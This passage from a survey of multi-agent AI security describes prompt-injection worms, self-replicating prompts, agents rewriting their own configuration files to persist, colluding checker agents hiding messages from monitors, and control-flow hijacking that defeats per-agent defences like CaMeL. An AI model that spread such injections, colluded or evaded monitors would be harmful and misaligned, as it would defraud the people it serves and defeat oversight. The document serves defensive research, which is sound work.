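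Research on the better-covered paths has gaps too. Researchers have studied how a compromise spreads far more than how to clean up afterwards, and Yang and colleagues found little controlled evidence on leaks through timing or network traffic. Chu found a similar gap in a survey of 116 papers, where only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3%) were for attacks that target coordination, the wider ecosystem or governance and that either build up across sessions or lie hidden. One person did all the classifying, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it stayed below 9% under modest changes to the coding.

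### What the other agents contribute

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in an attack. The office can use them to judge whether its connections made matters worse, which it can't tell from the attack's path alone.

The harm is *inherited* if it would be about as likely without the interaction. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 arrangements of agents on harmful browser, desktop and coding tasks that other researchers had written for single agents. The attacker was a user who openly asked for something harmful. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed two of 44 desktop tasks when it worked alone and two when it worked as an orchestrator with two specialists. The numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the specialists helped.

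The harm is *amplified* if a single agent could cause it but the interaction makes it more likely or more serious. In the same study's browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks alone and 31 as an orchestrator with four specialists, one each for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75 to 45. Hagag and colleagues think the orchestrator split up the work without evaluating it, while each specialist received only an innocent-looking instruction, such as a request to click a button. The split system also completed more of the harmless tasks (97.6% against 92.9%), so a test of its usefulness would not have revealed the problem.

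Hagag and colleagues then kept the four specialists and changed the connections. When the specialists worked in a fixed sequence, the system completed 16 harmful tasks. When they talked to each other directly and each could see the whole task, it completed 7. This fits the explanation that agents refuse less when they see less of the task. The single agent completed 10, but on 100 tasks that difference is too small to show that the connected group was safer than one agent. The connected group also completed fewer of the harmless tasks (81%).

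No arrangement was the safest on all the tasks. On the harmful coding tasks, the fixed sequence was the worst, completing 42.5% against 9.4% for a single agent. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks. Better training may therefore remove much of this amplification. The study didn't test hidden instructions or hostile members, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of them.

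In the third role, the harm is *created by combination*. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, split an attack into two harmless-looking pieces, a phrase in the user's request and a passage in the hidden instructions of an agent from an outside supplier. The attack was meant to work only if the system routed the phrase to that agent. They ran the system with neither piece, with each piece alone and with both, which is the right comparison for testing whether the harm depends on the combination.

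The two pieces worked more often together than either did alone, although one piece sometimes worked by itself after the attackers had optimised the placement. The experiment doesn't prove that the attack needs several agents, since one agent that received both pieces would presumably behave the same way. But the multi-agent system lets the pieces arrive separately, so a filter that checks one message at a time never checks them together.

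Finally, some harms are *defined only between agents*. The office has two checking agents because it expects them to make separate mistakes. If each wrongly approves 5% of doctored invoices and their errors are independent, the chance that both approve the same one is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one in 400. If the two agents secretly coordinate so that they always approve the same invoices, the chance is 5%, or one in 20. Each agent is exactly as accurate as before, but the second check has become worthless.

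Collusion requires at least two agents, so a tester has to keep both and vary the link between them. If the rate of joint approvals falls from 5% towards 0.25% when the tester cuts their communication, the link was probably responsible. If it stays at 5%, the agents may share something else, such as the same model or the same poisoned document. Reading their messages might not show whether they colluded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes experiments in which language models passed each other hidden messages in ordinary-looking text while equally capable models monitored them.

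The comparisons for the four roles are:

| Role of interaction | What to compare | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The group, and one agent with the same task, tools and permissions | The harm is about as frequent and severe in both |
| Amplified | The group, and one agent with the same task, tools and permissions | One agent can cause the harm, but the group makes it more frequent or worse |
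| Created by combination | Each piece or step alone, then all together | The harm appears only when they combine |
| Defined between agents | The same agents with the link removed or changed | The shared property fails or recovers as the link changes |

These comparisons are harder to run than they look in the table. Dividing a job among agents usually changes the prompts, tools and memory as well as the connections, and any of these could explain a different result. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting what else changed.

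### How often researchers make the comparison

Yang and colleagues found 44 works in their collection whose main purpose was to evaluate security. Of these, 21 studied effects that might be inherited or amplified, but only 6 of them ran the same attack on a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on the system they tested, but they don't show whether one agent would have done better, worse or the same.

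Of the 36 works on effects with no single-agent counterpart, only 12 made a comparison that focused on the relation between agents, for instance by removing or masking individual communication links. The other 24 used some other control or had no clear comparison of this kind. The 21 and the 36 add up to more than 44 because some works studied both kinds of effect.

Detailed logs alone don't establish what caused an event. Twenty of the evaluations used a full record of each run, but only one of those included an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A log may show that the reader agent received a doctored invoice before the payments agent sent money, but not that the invoice caused the payment. The office could test this by replaying the run without the reader's message and checking whether the payment still happens.

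### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Researchers calculated their own attack success rate in 13 of the 44 works, but they didn't all count the same thing. For example, an attack on a system of five agents might corrupt three of them in every one of ten runs, but get money to the thief in only one run. A researcher could correctly report a success rate of 60% by counting corrupted agents, 10% by counting stolen payments, or 100% by counting runs in which any agent was corrupted.

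The studies by Hagag and Arif differ in this way. Hagag and colleagues counted the harmful tasks that the system finished, with a language model as the main judge. Arif and colleagues counted a success when the compromised agent's output contained a marker word, which stood in for harmful behaviour. Arif's attack reached 100% in some settings, while the highest figure for GPT-4o on Hagag's browser tasks was 38%, with two specialists. Because the studies measured different things, these figures don't show that Arif's attack is more dangerous.

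A single rate for the whole run also doesn't show how far an attack got. An injection that the reader agent ignores and one that corrupts four agents before a clerk stops the payment both count as failed attacks. Yang and colleagues want researchers to state the unit, such as "per message" or "per run", and to report each stage separately when they make claims about how attacks spread.

### Is this a field of its own?

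*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda led by Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, argues that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so securing each one is not enough. Existing fields each cover a part of the problem. Cryptographers have long known how to let parties that don't trust each other compute together, but their guarantees don't extend to agents that communicate in free-form language. Network scientists can model how failures spread, but their models don't specify an attacker. Research on AI security has mostly tested one model at a time.

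The agenda also argues that if colluding agents can hide their messages well enough, even someone who reads every word couldn't tell a conspiracy from an ordinary conversation. Defenders would then have to limit the damage agents can do together, for example through permissions and spending limits, instead of relying on detecting collusion.

The audit supports part of this case. Collusion is a separate kind of problem by definition, since it can't happen with one agent. There is also good evidence that connections can amplify harm, though some of it comes from the same circle of researchers, as Schroeder de Witt is a co-author of the study by Hagag and colleagues. The audit doesn't support any general claim about how much interaction worsens security. Most of the evaluations that could have measured this lacked the necessary comparison, so the size of the effect is largely unknown. Interaction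 may sometimes improve security, and the agenda acknowledges that a multi-agent system might be more robust than a single agent if its members can make up for one another's faults.

The agenda also defines the field very broadly, including anything that can affect a society of agents, even a phishing email to one of the developers. Under the test from Yang and colleagues, phishing would remain an ordinary security problem unless the connections between agents changed what the phisher could achieve. This narrower definition is more useful to the invoice office because it separates attacks the office might prevent by connecting its agents differently from attacks that need a fix elsewhere.

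Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately concentrate on threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet observed. This is sensible while companies are still designing the protocols, because protocols are easier to change before everyone depends on them. But many of these threats concern open networks, where agents with different owners meet as strangers, and researchers have hardly tested such networks. In 42 of the 44 audited evaluations, the membership was fixed before the run began. The other two let agents create new agents, but only under a single administrator. The evaluations therefore provide very little evidence about what happens when an unknown supplier's agent contacts the office, gradually earns its trust and later has to be shut out.

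## How does an attack spread from one agent to another?

Of the attack paths that Yang and colleagues describe, spread from agent to agent most closely resembles an attack on ordinary software, the *computer worm*. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, often without anyone clicking on anything. The Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread across the internet, disabled about a tenth of it, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. One way it got into machines was through a *buffer overflow*. It sent a network program more data than the program had reserved space for, and the machine ran part of that data as code.

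Such a worm needs a flaw in every machine it enters, and its author has to choose the flaws in advance. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days by exploiting a flaw that already had a patch. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching a worm's fixed list of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. A patched machine is also immune to later copies that use the same flaw.

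### What takes the place of the code flaw

Agents that work together have to read one another's output. Since a language model does not firmly separate instructions from other text, a sentence one agent writes can act as an instruction to the next. An injected instruction can spread if the agent that reads it repeats it somewhere another agent will read it.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named this kind of text an *adversarial self-replicating prompt*. Let G be the model, x the self-copying text, and w and y whatever comes before and after it in the input. The symbol ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. The attack works if

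G(w ‖ x ‖ y) = payload ‖ x

The payload is the harmful part of the output, such as a list of private phone numbers. The output also repeats x, so the next agent to read that output receives the same attack.

None of this requires a programming error. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, assume an attacker who can only put text where an agent will read it, with no access to the agent's files, code or weights. The agent then saves notes and sends messages, as it is permitted to do. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) observes that injections travel over the same connections that agents use for legitimate coordination. Attacks along its 14 routes through a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added defences. The office could stop an attack from spreading by cutting those connections, but then its agents could no longer work together.

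### The first experiments

Cohen and colleagues built an email assistant that drafted replies automatically. It stored every message, including any from an attacker. When a new message arrived, it looked up the most relevant old ones and added them to the model's input, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If somebody else later wrote to the victim, the assistant might retrieve the attacker's email, follow its instructions, and send a reply containing private data and a copy of the attack. The recipient's assistant would store that reply and could then spread the attack in the same way.

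The researchers tested this on 50 real emails from one author's account, using GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. The results for Gemini depended on how many old emails the assistant retrieved:

| Old emails retrieved | Chance that they include the attack | Copying and data theft both succeed | Incoming emails per spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
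| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

Retrieving more emails made the attack more likely to reach the model but less likely to work once it got there, so the worm spread best when the number of emails retrieved was moderate.

The researchers tested a laboratory assistant with one person's mail and measured individual replies instead of releasing the worm among many users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. That version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. The stolen data went to the other users in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker.

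*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that used an image instead of text. The study simulated agents that could see pictures, each with its own name, personality and photo album. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and added the picture to its own album. Gu and colleagues altered one picture so that an agent holding it would almost always choose it and both agents in the conversation would produce a particular harmful text. In a group of 256 agents, about 90% had produced the text by round 16 and more than 99% by round 24.

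They also ran the simulation with a million agents and infected almost all of them within 32 rounds. In the paper's opening figure, the simulation starts with one infected agent, but according to the text, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation. The text must be right, because an infected agent can pass the picture to at most one partner per round, and only when it asks the question, which happens half the time. The number of carriers can therefore grow by at most half each round on average, which would turn one carrier into only about 290,000 after 31 rounds.

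The attackers in this experiment could calculate gradients through the agents' model and had sample conversations from a similar group, advantages that an outsider would usually lack. The agents only chatted about pictures. Ordinary written injections, tried for comparison, infected none of them.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that written attacks could spread too. One experiment linked up to five agents in a chain, starting with one that read an outside document. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an attack that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could go further. Once an attack succeeds, a more capable model can spread it more reliably. GPT-4o garbled the copies less often than the older GPT-3.5 and carried out the harmful tasks more accurately.

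Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the attack's importance at 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the attack died out after three turns. The researchers then added a sentence to the attack telling the model to rate it 10, which it did every time. This version reached all the agents in a town of ten in about five turns. To make infection possible, however, Lee and Tiwari had overridden the agents' original system instructions, which an outsider could not normally do.

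### Newer models and real products

Researchers have since moved from purpose-built simulations to software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands on its owner's computer and chat in group channels. It reads plain-text configuration files whenever it starts, and it can edit them.

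The attack caused an agent to add new steps to its own configuration file. One step ran the payload each time the agent started, and another passed the attack to other agents in the channel. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials of each combination of three routes, three payloads and five models, or 2,250 in all. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the payload after a restart and later passed the attack on.

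| Route | Overall success | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 37–73% |
| A *skill*, an add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 53–91% |
| The instructions themselves, sent as a message | 55% | 31–96% |

The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. It also spread along chains of up to five agents. It infected an average of 4.8 agents per chain when it spread through a marketplace skill, because every victim received an identical file. The average was only 3.0 when it spread through messages, because each model reworded the instructions slightly and they gradually became vaguer.

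Some models spread the attack without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 ran the payload in 48% of trials but passed the attack on in 55%. An administrator who looked only for harmful commands would miss some of the agents that spread the attack.

The agents and their code were real, but the setting was simpler than a public channel. The agents met on a private relay, with no other traffic to distract them and no people who might notice a strange request. Each attack also had up to three attempts of eight conversational turns. Zhang and colleagues expect real attacks to spread more slowly.

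*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes a demonstration in a widely used commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The researcher, Håkon Måløy, hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text. When someone used the document as a source, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which could then infect another. Because a person has to reuse a document at each step, this worm would spread only as fast as people share files.

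Other evidence is less direct. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an email sent to a Gmail user made Google's Gemini assistant reveal the subject of another message. It also explains how an attacker could extend this into a worm that emails the victim's contacts, but the researchers did not build one. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found self-copying prompt injections in simulated environments. Agents copied them into emails and files, but *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

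These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on current software, but none was an outbreak among agents used by the public. In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still described such an outbreak as something that might happen once more people let AI read their email.

### When a small infection grows

Epidemiologists have a simple model for diseases that people can catch more than once, and it also works for agents. Let p be the share of agents that carry the attack. In each round, a carrier would infect β others on average if none of them had the attack already. Since only a share 1 − p are still uninfected, the new infections amount to βp(1 − p). A share γ of the carriers recover, perhaps because an administrator cleans them or because newer entries push the attack out of their memory. The share in the next round is

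p′ = p + βp(1 − p) − γp

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so p is multiplied by about 1 + β − γ each round. A small infection therefore grows only if β is greater than γ. If it does grow, it levels off at p = 1 − γ/β, where new infections balance recoveries.

Suppose that 10 agents out of 1,000 carry an attack. Each carrier sends messages to two others per round, and 15% of those messages would infect an uninfected recipient, so β = 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. Administrators clean 10% of the carriers per round, so γ = 0.1. In the first round, the new infections are

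0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.003

or about three agents, while one recovers. The share of carriers rises from 1% to 1.2%, which looks harmless. But it reaches about 6% after 10 rounds, 26% after 20 and 55% after 30, and it eventually settles at 67%. If better training reduced the 15% to 4%, β would be 0.08. The infection would then shrink by about 2% per round and die out, even though some messages would still infect their recipients.

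Cleaning an infected agent differs from patching software because the agent can catch the attack again. Preventing an outbreak doesn't require a model to resist every attack, but removing infections does little good if agents catch them faster than administrators can remove them.

Gu and colleagues derived the same equation for *Agent Smith*, with β/2 in place of β because only half the agents can transmit in each round. Their attack therefore grows only when β exceeds 2γ. Zhang and colleagues used a related model to project how *AgentWorm* might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each contact five others per cycle. With 5% of carriers recovering per cycle, about 95% of the agents ended up infected even if all of them ran Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant language model. With 50% recovering, the share was between 37% and 58%, depending on the language model. These figures are hard to apply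 to real installations because the projection assumes every agent has five contacts and attacks succeed as often as they did in the laboratory.

The equation also assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, whereas real agents have particular partners. In a chain, an attack has to get past every agent. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks sent as messages succeeded at 74% of the steps they reached. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of completing five steps would be 0.74⁵, or about 22%. For marketplace skills, the rate was 96%, which would give a chance of about 82%.

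An orchestrator makes it much easier for an attack to spread. If 20 specialists talk only to the orchestrator, the 21 agents average fewer than two connections each, but an attack can travel from any specialist to the orchestrator in one step and to all the other specialists in the next. The average number of connections can therefore understate the risk in a network with a highly connected centre.

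Running a mix of models can lower β. If only half of the 1,000 agents run a model that follows the attack, half of the messages go to agents that ignore it, and β falls from 0.3 to 0.15. That is still above γ, so the attack would keep spreading. It would stop in this example only if fewer than a third of the agents ran the vulnerable model.

### What survives after the source is gone

An attack that lasts longer in memory has a lower γ. In *Agent Smith*, each agent's album held a limited number of pictures, and new pictures replaced old ones. The attack spread more slowly when the album held two pictures instead of ten. Modern agents are often designed to remember things for much longer.

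*AgentWorm* documents a case of this from 2026. Zhang and colleagues infected agents in 90 trials and restarted each one five times. The instructions stayed in the configuration file in all 90 trials. Depending on the route, the agents carried out the payload again after 78% to 90% of the restarts. Deleting the original message would have made no difference, because the instructions were already in the configuration file.

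Zha and Wang describe the general pattern as a sequence. An agent writes an attacker's text to a file f at time t₁, a model reads f at time t₂, and the agent takes a risky action at time t₃, with

t₁ < t₂ < t₃

Ordinary access rules check each of these steps separately, and all three may be legitimate. Zha and Wang argue that the second step is the most dangerous because the text can't influence the agent until a model reads it. Security specialists, however, usually worry about who can change a file and treat reading mainly as a threat to secrecy.

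Many agents read their files on a schedule. In three agent programs that Zha and Wang tested, the attack entered a list of pending tasks that the agent checked at regular intervals. It then spread along chains of three agents with no human action after the first message. In one of the programs, the attack persisted but could not spread when the researchers switched off messaging, and it could spread but did not persist when they switched off file writing instead.

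Agents often store a summary instead of the original text. This can weaken an attack, as it did when *AgentWorm* spread by message, but attackers can prepare for summarising. Zha and Wang used one model to write candidate attacks, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third to check whether the instructions had survived. Attacks refined this way kept their meaning more often, even when the wording changed.

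A summary can also hide where a claim came from. Suppose the thief's invoice leads the reader agent to note in the common memory that the timber supplier has a new account number. The orchestrator later condenses a month of notes into "supplier details updated and confirmed". The office may find and delete the invoice, but a search for the thief's wording won't find the summary, so the next payment may still go to the thief.

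Permissions can also outlast an attack. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an infected agent with few permissions sent text to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent ran what the attacker wanted under its own authority. If the invoice office's orchestrator gave the payments agent standing approval for the new account during the attack, that approval would remain after someone cleaned both agents' memories. An agent created during the attack might also inherit the permission. Finding and reversing these effects requires a record of what each agent derived from the invoice, and it is a separate task from blocking the next attack.

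### Many agents, one model

Security specialists call a network a *monoculture* when most of its computers run the same software. One exploit may work on all of those computers, just as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety of crop. Agents built on one model have a similar weakness because they share the same weights, even when their names and jobs differ. The agents in *Agent Smith* had different personalities and conversations, but the same picture worked on nearly all of them.

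Identical computers with identical settings usually respond to an exploit in the same way, but a language model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so an attacker can succeed by trying again. In the *AgentWorm* trials, the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 was 54% on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts.

Running agents on several different models can limit an attack's spread. The *AgentWorm* message that succeeded in 96% of trials on Minimax-M2.5 succeeded in only 31% on Kimi-K2.5. But malicious marketplace skills worked more than half the time on all five models tested, each from a different developer. Installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions, so the attack relied on behavior that the models had in common.

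Attackers can also target a group of agents that run on different models. Gu and colleagues ran half of their simulated agents on one model and half on another, then built a picture designed to work on both models. It infected almost all of the agents. Attacks often transfer between models even when they aren't designed to.

Using different agent software does not reliably stop an attack either. Zhang and colleagues adapted their marketplace attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans new skills for suspicious patterns. The attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. Zha and Wang's attack spread between different programs without adaptation because the agents shared a messaging channel and could all read the same language.

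Diversity may also become less useful against software worms. Guan and colleagues built a worm that carries an openly available language model and uses it to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and the software of small connected devices, each with a common weakness that the researchers had planted. Over seven days, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. If one flaw were patched, the worm could look for another.

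How well a mixture of models protects the invoice office depends on which model each agent runs and how the agents share information. If the reader agent and the orchestrator run on resistant models, they may stop an attack before it reaches a vulnerable payments agent. But if all three agents read the common memory directly, the attack can reach the payments agent without going through the other two.

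## If every agent is secure, is the whole system secure?

The invoice office could protect and test its reader agent, its orchestrator and its payments agent one at a time, then connect them once all three have passed. This works only if the tested property is *composable*, meaning that a system has the property whenever all of its parts do. Some properties are composable. For example, three agents with no tool for transferring money don't acquire one by exchanging messages. Resistance to a stranger's instructions isn't composable, because agents have to follow instructions from one another.

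### Honest agents and a hostile web page

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested control-flow hijacking on three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The attacker controlled none of the agents, only a web page or file that the user asked the system to open. One part of the system could read that page or file, and another could run code.

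Agents in such a group send each other content, such as the text of a page, and reports about the work, such as whether a step succeeded or what went wrong. The attacker wrote content that looked like one of these reports. The reading agent passed it on, the orchestrator mistook it for a real report and revised the plan, and the system followed the new plan and ran the attacker's program. The reading agent had become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the attacker's request reached the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent.

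The paper reports that the malicious page succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged over the models for each framework and orchestrator. Averaging its results for individual models gives higher figures for AutoGen, 67% to 77%, and the paper seems to have swapped its AutoGen averages for web pages with those for local files. The attack succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o-mini when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Three older injection texts had success rates of only 0% or 1% on the same systems.

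The models' refusals gave little protection. When a user asked GPT-4o directly to run malicious code, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. Inside the groups of agents, it ran the code from the web page in 58% to 90% of trials. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the program.

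These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also doesn't show that the harm requires several agents. Triedman and colleagues compared different attack texts on the same groups of agents, so the new text might also have fooled a single agent that could both browse and run code. A stricter test would start with agents whose defence provably works when each acts alone.

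### Three protected agents

CaMeL, in which a planner writes a program before anything reads the untrusted data, offers that kind of defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator directed them. The user asked the agents to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarising all the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

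1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program that would fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary.
2. The database agent's planner wrote a query. The records came back with the planted text among them, but no planner had read it.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
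4. The notification agent regards whoever calls it as its user. Its planner therefore read the whole sentence as a trusted request, including the planted text, and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

The first two programs were the same with and without the attack. Each agent stuck to a plan based on what its own user had asked for, so each kept its control-flow integrity, but the system did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted just by passing to the next agent.

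The same mistake is easy to make in the invoice office. Its orchestrator might write this plan:

```
details = ask_reader_agent("Find the latest timber invoice")
ask_payments_agent("Pay this invoice: " + details)
```

The second line joins the office's instruction to a stranger's text, much as the faulty supplier form joined a query to a visitor's input. The orchestrator's interpreter still records that `details` came from outside, but the payments agent receives one sentence from its user, with nothing to show where the instruction ends and the stranger's text begins.

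The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go. A list of approved recipients would have blocked the outside address. A policy based on the data's labels probably wouldn't have, because the notification agent's planner copied the summary into its own program without the labels, as though the user had typed it.

### The theorem

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this is a general problem in one common kind of system. The agents form a tree, in which each agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it as a tool and acts as its user. If such a system has at least two agents, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, it lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has that property.

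The proof depends on an *expressivity assumption*, which requires agents to be flexible in two ways:

- For any tool an agent has, some request will make the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request will make it use the first and then the second, with an input to the second that depends on the first result.

A subordinate agent counts as a tool here, and the two tools may be the same. The assumption is mild, since an orchestrator that couldn't pass one agent's findings to another wouldn't be very useful.

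The agent with the untrusted tool, A, has a subordinate or a parent because the system has at least two agents.

Suppose A has a subordinate, B, and some request makes A use the tool and then call B with an instruction that depends on the result. B plans from that instruction, so text from outside has influenced B's plan.

Suppose instead that A has a parent, P. To handle some request, P calls A, which uses the tool and returns the result. P then calls A again with an instruction that depends on that result, so A now plans from outside text that it fetched during the first call. In the invoice office, this could happen if the orchestrator asked the reader agent to open an email, then pasted the answer into a new request to find any documents the email mentioned.

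The theorem proves that some request opens the gap, but not how often ordinary requests do or how often an attacker would succeed. The office could avoid the problem by making its agents less flexible. If ordinary code let the orchestrator send the payments agent only requests from a fixed list, a hidden sentence couldn't reach the payments agent, but the office would have to anticipate every request it might need.

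Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that have to take over one particular agent. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, text in public records makes a database agent open private records too. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL on every agent, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to rule out a success rate as high as about 45% at 95% confidence, so the better evidence is CaMeL's design, which prevents text in the records from adding a query to the plan.

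### Secure parts in ordinary software

Researchers in conventional security encountered the problem of composition decades earlier. *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project description, notes that components that are secure in isolation may be insecure when combined, and that attackers have exploited such combinations in web browsers and network protocols.

Much of the theory concerns noninterference, which for secrecy means that changing secret data must not change what the public sees. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a version that several practical programming tools enforce. This version ignores anything an observer could learn from a program that stops producing output. They showed that two systems can each satisfy it and still be insecure when they run side by side.

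For example, suppose the secret is either "yes" or "no". One program publishes the letter A if the secret is "no", and otherwise runs forever without publishing anything. The other publishes B if the secret is "yes", and otherwise runs forever. Each program can publish only one letter, so its output is always the same apart from its silence, which the condition disregards. When both programs run, the letter that appears reveals the secret.

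One way to keep the whole system secure is to require a stronger property of its parts. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property called *restrictiveness*, which limits what users can infer about secrets. It is composable, meaning that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. The other way is to limit the connections. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves that noninterference is preserved under composition if there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output returns to that part, even through other parts. It also gives a method for connecting parts safely when there is feedback.

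Agents can lose their integrity even without feedback, as in the first case of the agent proof, where information flows only from A to B. The problem is how the two are connected. When engineers connect conventional components under these theorems, a secret output feeds an input that the next component also treats as secret. But the orchestrator's sentence is an untrusted output, and it feeds an input that the payments agent treats as trusted. Making the payments agent stricter wouldn't fix this, because an agent that distrusted its own user couldn't do its job. The connection has to preserve the difference between trusted and untrusted text.

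### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues built that kind of connection and called it *multi-CaMeL*. An agent that calls another now fills in two fields, one for the instruction and one for data. The invoice office's plan would become:

```
details = ask_reader_agent("Find the latest timber invoice")
ask_payments_agent(
    message = "Pay the invoice stored under 'details'",
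    variables = {"details": details}
)
```

The payments agent's planner reads the message but not the invoice. It writes a program that fetches `details` at run time, and the agent's quarantined model can then extract the total. The value is passed separately from the fixed text, as in a parameterised query.

A planner could still break the rule and paste the invoice into the message, so the interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output. This removes the step that both cases of the proof rely on. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request, and each subordinate's plan depends only on messages from the plans above it. The interpreter also keeps labels attached to data as it passes between agents, so the office could apply one set of policies across the whole system. As with a single CaMeL agent, a thief can still influence which branch of a plan runs but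 can't add a new one.

To measure the effect, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted attacks that others had used to test CaMeL. They divided each set of tools among two to four specialist agents, with an orchestrator in charge. They tested five models, running each on 949 attacked tasks under each of three arrangements: no CaMeL, CaMeL on each agent separately, and multi-CaMeL. They also ran 97 tasks without attacks to measure how much useful work each arrangement could do.

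| Model | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
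| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. The other three average 1.2%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not prove GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks came from a fixed collection.

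Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks that had succeeded. About nine of more than 4,700 attempts (0.2%) still worked, all through boundary laundering. Under the theorem, this gap always exists. Few attacks got through it here, but their goals were written for single agents, and an attacker who targeted the handover between agents could probably succeed more often.

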